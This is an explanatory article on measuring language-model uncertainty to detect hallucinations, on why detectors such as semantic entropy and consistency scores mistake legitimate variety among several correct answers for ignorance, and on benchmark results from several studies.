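# Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Language Model Answers: Detecting Hallucinations When Several Answers Are Correct

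## Two reasons a language model's answers can vary

A language model is a program that continues text. It builds an answer to a question piece by piece, usually picking each piece partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers on different runs. Some of these answers are hallucinations, meaning they are fluent but false or made up. Many methods for detecting hallucinations ask the model the same question several times, compare the answers, and treat disagreement as a sign that the model lacks the relevant knowledge.

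This is a sensible test for questions with one correct answer, because a model that has learned a fact tends to repeat it, while a model that hasn't tends to guess differently each time. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a study of where a model's uncertainty comes from, includes a request with many correct answers: an example of an animal that lives in the desert. A model that knows deserts well may answer camel, then scorpion, then fennec fox. These answers are all correct, yet they differ as much as three guesses would. Telling this kind of variation apart from guessing is a problem for *uncertainty quantification*, the field that tries to measure how far to trust a model's output.

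### Answers as probabilities

A language model produces an answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the question and the answer so far. The probability of the whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Sampling means drawing answers according to these probabilities, so an answer with probability 0.3 should appear in about three runs out of ten.

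The probabilities of exact wordings are a poor measure of a model's uncertainty, because the same answer can be worded in many ways. Asked for the capital of France, a model might give "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.3, "The capital is Paris" with 0.15 and "Lyon" with 0.05. The first three wordings mean the same thing. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore group answers by meaning before measuring uncertainty. Each group of answers with the same meaning is a *meaning class*, and the probabilities of the classes make up the *answer distribution*, which here is 0.95 for Paris and 0.05 for Lyon. Researchers can't list every answer a model might give, so they estimate the distribution from a small number of samples (ten per question in most of the experiments by Farquhar and colleagues).

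The usual measure of how spread out such a distribution is comes from information theory. The *entropy* of a distribution with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on is

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

With two equally likely answers and natural logarithms, the entropy is −(0.5 × log 0.5 + 0.5 × log 0.5), or about 0.69. With four equally likely answers it is −4 × (0.25 × log 0.25), or about 1.39. Each doubling of the number of equally likely answers adds another 0.69, and a model that always gives the same answer has an entropy of zero. When the answers are not equally likely, the entropy falls between zero and the value for the same number of equally likely answers. In the Paris example, the four wordings have an entropy of 1.14, but the two meaning classes have an entropy of only 0.20, which much better reflects that the model is nearly sure. Entropy computed over meaning classes is called *semantic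 entropy*, and one of the best-known hallucination detectors uses it as its score.

### Ignorance and legitimate variety

The distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is much older than language models. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) introduces it by comparing a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili would give even odds in both cases, but a dictionary would settle only the question about the word. Uncertainty that more information can remove, as with the word, is called *epistemic*, from the Greek for knowledge. Uncertainty that remains, as with the coin, is called *aleatoric*, from the Latin *alea*, a game of dice.

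A language model's epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and a better model would not have it. Aleatoric uncertainty is the variation that remains even for a perfect model given the same input, for example because several answers are correct. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber et al., 2025) illustrates the two with medical questions. When the question is which hormone a person with type 1 diabetes lacks, the only right answer is insulin. But if it is which medication a person with type 2 diabetes should take, metformin, sulfonylureas and DPP-4 inhibitors are all plausible answers, though some are likelier than others.

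A badly trained model might answer the hormone question with insulin, cortisol and dopamine equally often, while a well-trained one might spread its answers to the medication question evenly over the three drugs. Both answer distributions have an entropy of log 3, about 1.10, even though two out of three hormone answers are false and none of the medication answers are.

Epistemic uncertainty can have causes other than a missing fact. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) list biased training data, unsuitable model designs, and questions unlike anything in the training data, such as questions in a rare language put to a model that learned mostly from English. A model's answers also don't always vary when it lacks knowledge. A model that has learned a popular misconception may repeat it in every sample, and Farquhar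 and colleagues say their method does not address errors of this kind.

Aleatoric uncertainty is defined with respect to a given input. Textbooks call it irreducible and use the coin toss as their standard example, but a coin obeys ordinary mechanics. In *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started*, Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2023) recorded 350,757 tosses by 48 people. Heads came up 50.0% of the time, but the coins landed on the side that had faced up at the start 50.8% of the time. This fits an earlier physical model in which a slight wobble keeps the starting side facing up for longer.

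The amount of "irreducible" uncertainty depends on what the observer has seen. Seeing the starting side lowers the entropy of the toss only from 0.6931 to 0.6930. Knowing who is tossing can help more. One of the 48 got the starting side in 60.1% of 2,800 tosses, which would bring the entropy down to about 0.67. This was the most extreme result in the group, so that person's true rate is probably a little lower. Someone who knew the exact force and spin of a toss could in principle predict the outcome. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2025) concludes more generally that the boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty has a clear meaning only within a particular model of the situation.

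Part of the variety in answers to the medication question would disappear with more information, although Tomov and colleagues present it as inherent in the task. A doctor who could see the patient's kidney function and current prescriptions would rule out some of the drugs. "Name one drug that treats type 2 diabetes" is a cleaner example of inherent variety because its correct answers don't depend on the patient. For a language model, it is natural to hold the input text fixed. Aleatoric uncertainty is then the variety a perfect model would still show after reading exactly that text.

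### Why answers differ, and what to do about it

Once the text is fixed, two different kinds of question leave a perfect model with several answers to give. An imperfect model's ignorance is a third cause of varied answers. *Why Don't You Know?* separates the three causes because each one calls for a different response.

Some questions, such as which side in the English Civil War fought for Charles I, have a single answer. If the model's sampled answers to such a question differ in meaning, the model is missing knowledge. It should then look the answer up in an outside source or abstain from answering.

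If the request is instead "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War," it is a *multi-answer question*, meaning a clear question for which any one of several answers is correct. A model may say Royalists on one run and Parliamentarians on the next. This variation is not a fault, so the model should simply answer.

A model's answers can also vary because the question is *underspecified*, meaning that it leaves out something needed to settle which answer is wanted. An example is "Who won the civil war?" Parliament won the English one, the Union the American one and the Nationalists the Spanish one. A model that has learned all three outcomes may still vary its answer. The right response is to ask the user which war they mean.

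If a system mistakes legitimate variety for ignorance, it withholds a correct answer or searches for something the model already knew. Mistaking ignorance for legitimate variety is worse, because the user then receives an invented answer presented as one of several good ones. If the user hasn't said which civil war they mean, searching for facts about civil wars won't reveal it. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that, for models that carry out tasks with tools, a method that reduces all uncertainty to one number cannot by itself identify the right response.

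Researchers disagree about where underspecified questions belong in the older two-way scheme. Lin and colleagues classify them as aleatoric uncertainty. Tomov and colleagues exclude them because a clarification can resolve them. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues object that it is contradictory to call uncertainty aleatoric, hence irreducible, and then propose reducing it by asking the user. Much of the disagreement depends on whether each group assumes the model can ask, because asking removes uncertainty that is irreducible from the text alone. *Position* (2025) argues more broadly that sorting uncertainty into two categories itself creates conflicts.

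Both causes can be present at once, as when a question has several correct answers and the model knows none of them. *Why Don't You Know?* separates the causes by checking the model's response against an answer key. It attributes the uncertainty to the variety of valid answers if the response matches any of them, and to missing knowledge if it matches none. This is reasonable for research, although it counts lucky guesses as knowledge, and those are not rare when a question has many right answers. A deployed system has no answer key. Underspecified questions are harder still, because it is difficult to say whether a model knows the answer when the meaning of the question is unclear.

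### How researchers grade a detector

A detector gives each answer an uncertainty score, and a good detector gives wrong answers higher scores than right ones. The most common measure of a detector's quality is the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the detector gives a random wrong answer a higher score than a random right one.

Suppose a model gives three right answers, with uncertainty scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8, and two wrong answers, with scores of 0.5 and 0.9. There are six ways to pair a wrong answer with a right one. The wrong answer has the higher score in every pair except 0.5 and 0.8, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A detector that guesses would get 0.5, and a perfect one would get 1.

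The problem in this example is the correct answer with a score of 0.8. It could easily be a reply to a question with several correct answers, where the model's samples disagreed only because more than one answer was right. If the detector marks every answer scoring above 0.4 as unreliable, this one becomes a *false flag*, a correct answer marked as unreliable.

The *prediction rejection ratio*, or PRR, grades the same scores by their use. Imagine throwing out the most uncertain answer, then the next, and so on, while checking what share of the remaining answers is correct. A useful score makes that share rise quickly. For the five answers above, it develops like this:

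| Answers rejected | Correct among the rest, using the scores | With a perfect ranking | With random rejection, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 60% |
| 2 | 67% | 100% | 60% |
| 3 | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| Average | 80% | 87% | 60% |

The PRR is the detector's gain over random rejection divided by the gain of a perfect ranking. In this case that is roughly (80 − 60) / (87 − 60), or 0.75. Zero means the score is no better than rejecting answers at random, and 1 means it is as good as a perfect ranking. (Researchers use the area under the full curve where this example uses a plain average of five points.)

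AUROC and PRR use different scales, so a PRR that looks poor beside an AUROC may describe the same performance. When Kang and colleagues tested semantic entropy with the model LLaMA-3 8B, it scored an AUROC of 0.80 and a PRR of 0.65 on trivia questions, and 0.70 and 0.42 on school mathematics problems. A detector based on the model's attention weights, which show how each token draws on earlier ones, scored 0.50 and −0.02 on the mathematics problems, so its PRR was slightly worse than random rejection. PRR values also depend on how many answers are rejected. *Why Don't You Know?* stops after rejecting 75% of the answers, because a system that rejects everything is useless, so its figures are not directly comparable with those of a study that continues until every answer is rejected.

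## How a single-answer detector scores an answer and why it flags correct ones

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) introduced semantic entropy in *Semantic Uncertainty* as a way to predict which of a model's answers are right. Farquhar and colleagues revised it a year later to detect *confabulations*, a narrower target than hallucinations in general. They define confabulations as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that an irrelevant detail such as the random seed can change them. In their example, a model given identical instructions each time sometimes names the target of the cancer drug sotorasib correctly (KRAS G12C) and sometimes incorrectly (KRAS G12D).

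The method detects only that the answers are arbitrary. Concluding that they are wrong depends on the question having one correct answer.

### Semantic entropy in five steps

1. The detector puts the same question to the model several times, changing only the random seed. Farquhar and colleagues draw ten answers at a temperature of 1, a setting that leaves the model's token probabilities as they are (though they cut off the least likely tokens). They draw one more at a temperature of 0.1, which strongly favours the likeliest tokens, and treat that one as the model's real answer.
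2. It sorts the ten answers into meaning classes. Two answers belong to the same class if each entails the other, so that if either is true, the other must be true as well. A language model makes this judgement with the question in view, because the single word "Paris" entails nothing by itself. The detector compares each new answer with one member of every existing class and opens a new class if none matches.
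3. It adds up the probabilities of the answers in each class, then divides by the total so that the classes sum to 1. Some companies don't reveal their models' token probabilities. In that case the detector can simply count, giving a class with six of the ten answers a probability of 0.6. Farquhar and colleagues found that counting works about as well.
4. It computes the entropy of these class probabilities.
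5. It compares the entropy with a threshold. If the entropy is higher, the system can refuse to answer, warn the user or look for help elsewhere.

The second step is the easiest to get wrong. Kuhn and colleagues checked their entailment model against 300 hand-labelled answers, and it was right about 93% of the time on trivia and 96% on reading comprehension. Some errors split a class that should stay whole. When a model dated the launch of a television service to "1998" on one run and "1 October 1998" on others, the detector put the two answers in different classes because the year does not entail the day, and so treated the model as uncertain. Other errors merge classes that should stay separate. Farquhar and colleagues report that the system once took "brain" and "central nervous system" to mean the same thing, although the question was which of them encephalitis inflames.

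Despite such errors, the method works fairly well on ordinary question sets. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, against 0.69 for entropy computed over exact wordings. An earlier count by Kuhn and colleagues helps to explain why. Ten samples contained an average of 1.89 different meanings on trivia questions that their largest model answered correctly, compared with 3.89 on those it answered incorrectly.

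The score applies to the question as a whole, and no step compares an answer with the facts. The answer that the user sees may not even be among the ten samples. The score is related to error because, if only one class can be correct and the largest class holds 60% of the samples, at least 40% of the samples must be wrong. If several classes can be correct, the same spread doesn't imply that any sample is wrong. A *single-answer detector* is a detector whose score is sound only if the question has one correct answer.

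In *Variability Need Not Imply Error*, Ilia and Aziz (2024) identify this premise and illustrate it with the question "What is a date?" A date can be a day, a fruit or a romantic evening. They imagine two models that each give answers that all differ. The first model's answers all fit some reading of the question, but the second model's include some that fit no reading. Semantic entropy gives both models the maximum score.

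Farquhar and colleagues state that their analysis does not distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Later descriptions are sometimes less careful. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) calls semantic entropy suitable for tasks with multiple valid answers, which is true only if those answers are different wordings of one fact rather than different facts.

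### The same assumption in other scores

A *consistency score* measures how far sampled answers agree, without necessarily computing an entropy. *SelfCheckGPT* (2023), an early method of this kind, is based on the idea that samples will contain consistent facts when the model has learned about the subject, but will diverge and may contradict one another when the model is making things up. In its simplest form, the score is the share of samples that agree with the answer under test. This assumes that correct answers agree with each other. If a question asks for a desert animal, "camel" and "scorpion" are both correct, but each sample that gives one lowers the score of the other.

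A detector can also use the probability of a single answer instead of sampling repeatedly. This assumes that a model gives most of the probability to an answer it has learned. But the probabilities of all possible answers sum to 1, so if a model gives four answers equal probability, none can have more than 0.25.

Correct answers compete for probability from the first token. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of naming a winner of the 1995 Nobel Prize in Physics, which Martin Perl and Frederick Reines shared. The model has to choose between "Martin" and "Frederick" before it can write anything else. The researchers found that the entropy over the 20 most likely first tokens in Llama 3.1 70B rose from 1.22 for questions with one correct answer to 1.68 for questions with six.

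Many detectors average over tokens to avoid penalising long answers, which partly hides a low probability on the first token. If "Martin" has a probability of 0.5 and the three tokens after it are certain, the whole answer has a probability of 0.5, but the average per token (a geometric mean) is 0.84. The first token affects this average less as the name gets longer.

*Stated confidence* is the number a model gives when someone asks how sure it is. It need not assume that only one answer is correct, since a model can be 95% sure that ibuprofen treats headaches whatever it thinks of other drugs. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the average stated confidence of Llama 3.1 70B barely moved, from 95% on questions with one correct answer to 92% on questions with six. The model was right only 48% and 62% of the time, so its confidence was steady but far too high. When the model instead had to list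 several candidates with a confidence for each, the resulting score fell from 82% to 57% between the same two groups of questions, because the model now divided its confidence among the candidates, much as probability is divided among sampled answers.

Some checks on stated confidence assume this competition between answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) adds up a model's confidence in the four options of a multiple-choice question. The total should be 100%, but the averages ranged from roughly 135% to 315%, depending on how confidence was measured and whether the answer came from the user or the model. Calling this overconfidence is fair, because only one option can be right. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) applies a similar check to alternatives that the model generates itself. It assumes the total will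 be around 100% when the model knows the answer, and higher when the model is guessing and finds many answers plausible. When asked to name a headache drug, however, a well-informed model should be nearly certain of both ibuprofen and acetaminophen (paracetamol), which gives a total close to 200%.

The detectors least affected by this problem ask the model whether one particular answer is true and use the probability of the reply "True" as the score. The model can accept ibuprofen without rejecting acetaminophen. In one version that Wang and colleagues tested, which also shows the model other candidate answers, average confidence was 88% whether a question had one correct answer or six. The method can still be less accurate than others, since a version of it averaged an AUROC of only 0.70 in the experiments where semantic entropy reached 0.79.

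### Eighteen right answers out of twenty

Wang and colleagues introduce their benchmark with two questions about painkillers and 20 sampled answers to each. The first question is about the active ingredient in Tylenol. Eighteen of the answers are acetaminophen, which is correct, and two are wrong. The second is a request for an over-the-counter headache drug. Eighteen answers are again correct, but they are split between ibuprofen, with 12, and acetaminophen, with six.

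For the Tylenol question, acetaminophen has a consistency score of 18/20, or 0.9. For the headache question, it is just as correct but scores 6/20, or 0.3. Wang and colleagues use 0.3 as the main figure, which is the score of the less common correct answer. A system that returned the most common answer would return ibuprofen, with a score of 0.6. Both scores are lower than the 0.9 for the Tylenol question, although the share of correct samples is the same.

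Semantic entropy changes in the same direction. Counting the two wrong answers as one class, and using natural logarithms (which give entropy in units called *nats*), the two scores are

Tylenol: −(0.9 log 0.9 + 0.1 log 0.1) ≈ 0.33

Headache: −(0.6 log 0.6 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.1 log 0.1) ≈ 0.90

The whole increase of 0.57 comes from the choice between two correct drugs. The split between ibuprofen and acetaminophen has an entropy of 0.64 among the 18 correct samples, which are 90% of the total, so it adds 0.9 × 0.64, or about 0.57. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector would accept the Tylenol answer and flag the headache answer. If the system had been about to recommend ibuprofen, the flag would be wrong.

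Now suppose a model that has learned fewer facts is given another question with a single answer: what is the active ingredient in Aleve? The answer is naproxen. The model answers "ibuprofen" 12 times, "naproxen" six times and "aspirin" twice.

| | Tylenol ingredient | Headache drug | Aleve ingredient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sizes of the classes | 18, 2 | 12, 6, 2 | 12, 6, 2 |
| Correct samples | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
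| Consistency of the most common answer | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Semantic entropy (nats) | 0.33 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The detector should flag the Aleve answer but not the headache answer, because the model's top answer is wrong in the Aleve case. Both have the same class sizes and therefore the same scores, so no threshold will separate them.

The detector is more likely to flag correct answers when a question has more of them. If a model spreads its answers evenly over k valid ones, the entropy is log k. With six valid answers that is 1.79 nats, twice the score of the model that got the Aleve question wrong in 14 of 20 samples. Each answer's consistency score is 1/6, or about 0.17.

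A model that gives all six correct answers equally often gets the worst possible score for six classes, while a model that can give only one of them and repeats it gets a perfect score of zero. The range of entropy varies from question to question, so Ilia and Aziz tried dividing it by the logarithm of the number of classes to put questions on a common scale. This does not solve the problem, because an even spread over two or more classes then always counts as maximum uncertainty, whether the answers are all right or all wrong.

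A threshold that suits single-answer questions may easily flag correct answers to questions that have several. In the trivia experiment by Kuhn and colleagues, the model's answers to each question it got wrong had nearly four different meanings on average. A model that knows four valid answers to a question and gives them all will produce about the same number of meanings.

### What ten samples miss

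These calculations treat the class sizes as known, but in practice a detector estimates them from a handful of answers, and the resulting entropy estimate tends to be too low. Ten samples can contain at most ten classes, so an entropy calculated from their counts cannot exceed log 10, or 2.30 nats. If a model can name 50 desert animals with equal probability, the true entropy is log 50, or 3.91 nats.

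Sampling can miss rare answers even when there are few classes. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, consider a model whose second most common answer is half as likely as the first, whose third is a third as likely as the first, and so on. Ten samples miss about half a class on average when there are four possible classes, and about one when there are five.

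The error matters most where many answers are possible. McCabe and colleagues compared entropy estimates made by counting answers in ten samples with estimates from 100 samples that also used the model's probabilities. On HotpotQA, where each question has one answer, the mean squared error ranged from 0.09 to 0.68 across five models. On BioASQ, a biomedical set with up to 15 reference answers per question, it ranged from 1.64 to 2.04. Farquhar and colleagues' advice that "5 or so is plenty" may hold for ranking answers to ordinary trivia questions, but five samples are too few to measure how many answers a model has.

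Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many species they failed to catch, and McCabe and colleagues borrow one of their solutions. If many classes appear only once in the sample, there are probably others that did not appear at all. With n samples, k observed classes and f classes that appear once, the estimated number of classes is

kn / (n − f)

If ten samples fall into five classes, three of them seen only once, the estimate is 5 × 10 / 7, or about seven classes. The formula fails if all ten answers differ, because it divides by zero. For that case the researchers use a second estimate based on how strongly the answers entail one another. Their combined correction reduced the error on every model and dataset they tried, to between 0.69 and 0.83 on BioASQ.

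Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, trace part of the problem to the third step of the algorithm, where the detector rescales the class probabilities to sum to 1. In their hypothetical example, a model gives five sampled answers to a question about whose coronation a march was written for. These answers account for 80% of the model's probability in one scenario and 40% in the other. Rescaling produces the same distribution in both, with 0.625 for George VI and 0.125 for each of three other classes. Semantic entropy is therefore 1.07 nats in both scenarios, even though unseen answers hold 20% of the probability in the first and 60% in the second.

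Correcting the entropy estimate does not stop the detector from flagging correct answers. McCabe and colleagues' corrected entropy detected errors better than the standard version across their four datasets combined. But the correction raises the score most for questions with many unseen classes, which may be more guesses or more correct answers. For the 50 desert animals, a perfect correction would raise the score from 2.30 to 3.91. McCabe and colleagues acknowledge that the methods they compare are better understood as indicators of variety in meaning than as direct measures of factual error.

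### When a model repeats one false answer

Single-answer detectors also make the opposite mistake, giving a perfect score to a false answer when the model repeats it in every sample, as it may with a popular misconception. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied such errors in *Too Consistent to Detect* by drawing 15 samples per question and selecting the wrong answers that every sample repeated. On science questions put to Llama 3.1 8B, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 for errors that varied between samples, but only 0.46 for the repeated ones.

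A result near 0.5 follows almost from the definition, because the researchers picked errors that the model repeated and the detector measures disagreement between answers. As models in the Llama and Qwen families grew from a few billion parameters to about 70 billion, errors that varied became much rarer, while the number of repeated errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. This kind of detector therefore can't detect a larger share of the remaining errors.

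*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* notes that models trained to follow instructions may give answers that vary little in meaning even when the models are uncertain. This can prevent false flags. If a model always answers "camel" when asked to name a desert animal, the detector finds no disagreement and accepts the answer. But the detector also accepts an invented date if the model repeats it every time.

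*From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in recent models, including GPT-5.4. Among questions on which a model hallucinated, the share with all samples in one class ranged from 39% on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions with several valid answers, to 99% on summaries of financial texts. For GPT-5.4, standard semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.62 on the paper's seven datasets, so on some of them it did no better than guessing.

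Besides repetition by the models, the way answers were sorted into classes may help explain these low figures. Pawar and colleagues turned each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and put answers with sufficiently similar numbers in the same class, without testing whether the answers entail each other. Two long financial summaries that differ in one company name can look almost identical by this measure. When the researchers used the degree of similarity directly, without sorting answers into classes, the AUROC for GPT-5.4 on the financial summaries rose from 0.49 to 0.75. Evidently the samples differed in ways that tracked errors, and sorting them into classes had discarded those differences.

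## How much detectors lose on multi-answer questions

When a question has several correct answers, a detector's confidence in correct answers can fall too low, and it can get worse at ranking them above wrong ones. The first problem can occur without the second. If a detector halved all its confidence scores, a fixed threshold would flag many more correct answers, but the AUROC and PRR would not change because they depend only on the order of the scores.

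Low confidence on multi-answer questions can lead to bad ranking when a system also receives single-answer questions. Suppose a detector gives a right answer 0.9 and a wrong one 0.4 on single-answer questions, and gives a right answer 0.3 and a wrong one 0.1 on multi-answer questions. The ranking is perfect within each kind. But when the detector ranks all four answers together, the right answer with 0.3 comes below the wrong answer with 0.4, and the AUROC is 3/4.

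Three studies have measured the damage on real models, and they disagree about how serious it is.

### Confidence falls while accuracy rises

Wang and colleagues built MACE, a benchmark of 12,000 questions that each have exactly one, two, four or six correct answers, with 3,000 questions for each number of answers. Every question asks for one example, such as one person who received a certain award between two given years. The researchers used only awards with a single winner per year, so they could add correct answers by widening the range of years. For rivers, they named up to three and asked for one country that any of them flows through. The other topics are political offices, administrative regions, languages and types of number, such as primes. The questions are formulaic, but their wording stays nearly the same as the number of answers changes.

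The researchers tested 15 confidence scores, drawing 20 samples per question for those that compare samples. They converted semantic entropy into a confidence with the formula e^(−H), which gives 1 when all samples agree and 1/k when k answers are equally likely. These are some of the averages for Llama 3.1 70B, in per cent:

| Correct answers per question | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.0 | 55.4 | 59.9 | 61.7 |
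| Consistency | 51.3 | 48.9 | 40.2 | 35.9 |
| Semantic entropy, as a confidence | 60.8 | 57.9 | 49.7 | 45.2 |
| Average probability per token | 77.6 | 76.4 | 73.0 | 71.0 |

On questions with one correct answer, consistency was on average close to the model's accuracy. On questions with six, the model was right more often, since any of the six counted as correct, but consistency was 26 points below accuracy.

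A score can become more accurate as it falls. The average probability per token was 30 points too high on single-answer questions but only nine points too high on questions with six answers. The model's overconfidence raises this score, and splitting probability between correct answers lowers it, so the two errors partly cancel out. The score would be too low for a model that was less overconfident.

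### The ranking suffers less

Wang and colleagues then measured how well each score ranked Llama 3.1 70B's answers, first on single-answer questions and then on all four groups combined.

| Score | AUROC, single-answer only | AUROC, all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 0.802 | 0.753 |
| Average probability per token | 0.809 | 0.738 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.789 | 0.725 |
| Probability of "True", with other candidates shown | 0.760 | 0.711 |
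| Stated confidence | 0.584 | 0.558 |
| Stated confidence, several candidates listed | 0.607 | 0.484 |

The paper concludes that nearly all the methods "collapse" on mixed questions. That describes the last row, where the AUROC drops to slightly below guessing, but it is too strong for the others. Consistency lost about 0.05 and was still the best of the 15 existing scores. (The researchers' own proposal, which adds up the scores of several answers, did slightly better.)

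Some scores hardly changed. One version of the true-or-false check, which prompts the model for a verdict repeatedly and counts how often it replies "True", went from 0.626 to 0.625. But consistency scores much higher even after its drop, so a detector's stability is a poor guide to whether it is worth using.

Three-quarters of the questions in the mixed set have several correct answers, which is probably a larger share than most systems would encounter. With fewer such questions, the overall AUROC would fall less, but users who asked multi-answer questions would still see too many correct answers flagged as hallucinations.

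### Why larger models lose more confidence

The consistency score of Llama 3.1 8B fell by 5.6 points between questions with one correct answer and questions with six. For the 70B version, which has about nine times as many parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training), it fell by 15.4 points. The other model families show the same pattern:

| Model | Consistency, 1 answer | Consistency, 6 answers | AUROC, single-answer only | AUROC, all four groups |
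|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 53.1 | 51.9 | 0.784 | 0.753 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 62.7 | 61.0 | 0.786 | 0.752 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 64.9 | 61.2 | 0.753 | 0.713 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 65.4 | 59.8 | 0.782 | 0.758 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.0 | 30.4 | 0.815 | 0.770 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 51.3 | 35.9 | 0.802 | 0.753 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.1 | 56.5 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 70.1 | 52.6 | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.1 | 73.2 | – | – |

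Wang and colleagues suspect that confidence drops more in larger models because they have learned more of the correct answers. A small model may have learned only one of six award winners and give that name every time, while a larger one may have learned four and vary among them.

To test this, the researchers estimated how many answers a model has learned by adding up the probabilities of the samples in each meaning class and counting the classes that totaled at least 0.1. Larger models had more such classes, and the difference grew with the number of correct answers. Confidence also fell less on difficult topics such as administrative regions, where a model has fewer correct answers to alternate between.

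The evidence is weaker for individual questions. If the explanation is right, a model should be less consistent on questions where it knows more answers. This was clearly true of GPT-4o. The rank correlation between its consistency and the number of answers it knew was −0.82 on single-answer questions and −0.68 on questions with six answers (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship, and 0 none). The correlations were only −0.39 and −0.06 for Llama 3.1 70B, and they were positive for the 8B version.

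The counting method may partly explain this result. It does not check whether the answers are correct. If a model's guesses vary so much that no class reaches 0.1, the count is zero and consistency is also low, which raises the correlation.

Size is also not the only factor. Qwen 2.5 72B lost 5.6 points, exactly as much as Llama 3.1 8B.

The last two columns of the table show that a large fall in confidence need not mean a large loss in ranking. Confidence fell nearly three times as much for Llama 3.1 70B as for the 8B version, but their AUROCs fell by almost the same amount (0.049 and 0.045). Qwen 2.5 7B's confidence hardly fell, but its AUROC still dropped by 0.031.

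Lucky guesses may explain part of this, since they are more common when several answers count as correct. A lucky guess deserves a low score, but that score reduces the detector's AUROC because the answer is correct. Some of the loss in AUROC would therefore remain even if a detector handled the split between correct answers perfectly.

### One subject, three versions of the question

*Why Don't You Know?* compared detectors on different versions of the same question. It used 592 multi-answer questions that *MAQA* (Yang, Yoo and Lee, 2024) had adapted from a public question set. GPT-5 drafted three versions of each question, and human annotators accepted, edited or rejected the drafts, which left 539 sets of three.

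In one example, the single-answer question is which Indo-Aryan language of the Jammu region became one of India's officially recognised languages in 2003 (Dogri). The underspecified version replaces the region's name with "that region", so the reader can't tell which language is meant. In a multi-answer version, any of India's officially recognised languages would be correct.

Five models answered the questions, and the researchers scored the answers with 16 detection methods. One of these, *semantic density*, measures how much of the probability of the sampled answers belongs to answers close in meaning to the one the user sees. The average PRRs for four of the methods were:

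| Method | Single-answer | Multi-answer | Single-answer and underspecified | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Consistency | 0.511 | 0.386 | 0.358 | 0.320 |

All 16 methods did worse on multi-answer questions, and their ranking changed. Semantic density and stated confidence were the two best on single-answer questions. On multi-answer questions, semantic entropy came first and stated confidence last.

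The second column covers only multi-answer questions, so mixing them with single-answer questions can't explain these losses, though it could explain those in MACE. Questions differ in how many correct answers they have, and models differ in how many of those answers they know. Some right answers therefore lose a lot of confidence while others lose none, which makes the scores of right and wrong answers overlap more. If all answers, right and wrong, lost the same amount of confidence, their ranking would not change.

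The averages hide large differences between models:

| Model | Accuracy, single → multi | PRR of semantic entropy | PRR of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.6% → 76.3% | 0.611 → 0.640 | 0.427 → 0.201 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 69.0% → 76.6% | 0.605 → 0.484 | 0.437 → 0.338 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 64.7% → 70.5% | 0.533 → 0.530 | 0.572 → 0.400 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 88.5% → 84.6% | 0.743 → 0.237 | 0.764 → 0.076 |
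| GPT-4.1 | 94.8% → 91.8% | 0.454 → 0.252 | 0.855 → 0.295 |

Llama 3.3 70B accounts for more than half of semantic entropy's average loss. The method's AUROC on that model fell from 0.85 to 0.65, a much larger drop than any in MACE. On Llama 3.1 8B, semantic entropy worked slightly better on multi-answer questions. The researchers offer the same explanation as Wang and colleagues, that larger models know more of the valid answers.

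The accuracy figures suggest this may not be the whole explanation. Naming any one of several valid answers should be easier than finding a particular one, and the three smaller models did get more multi-answer than single-answer questions right. The two larger models got fewer right. The clues in the single-answer versions may have helped the larger models more than the smaller ones, or the larger models may have given correct answers that were missing from the answer key. The annotators searched the web to verify the answer to each single-answer question, but for the multi-answer versions they were told to check only whether the listed answers fitted the question, not whether the list was complete.

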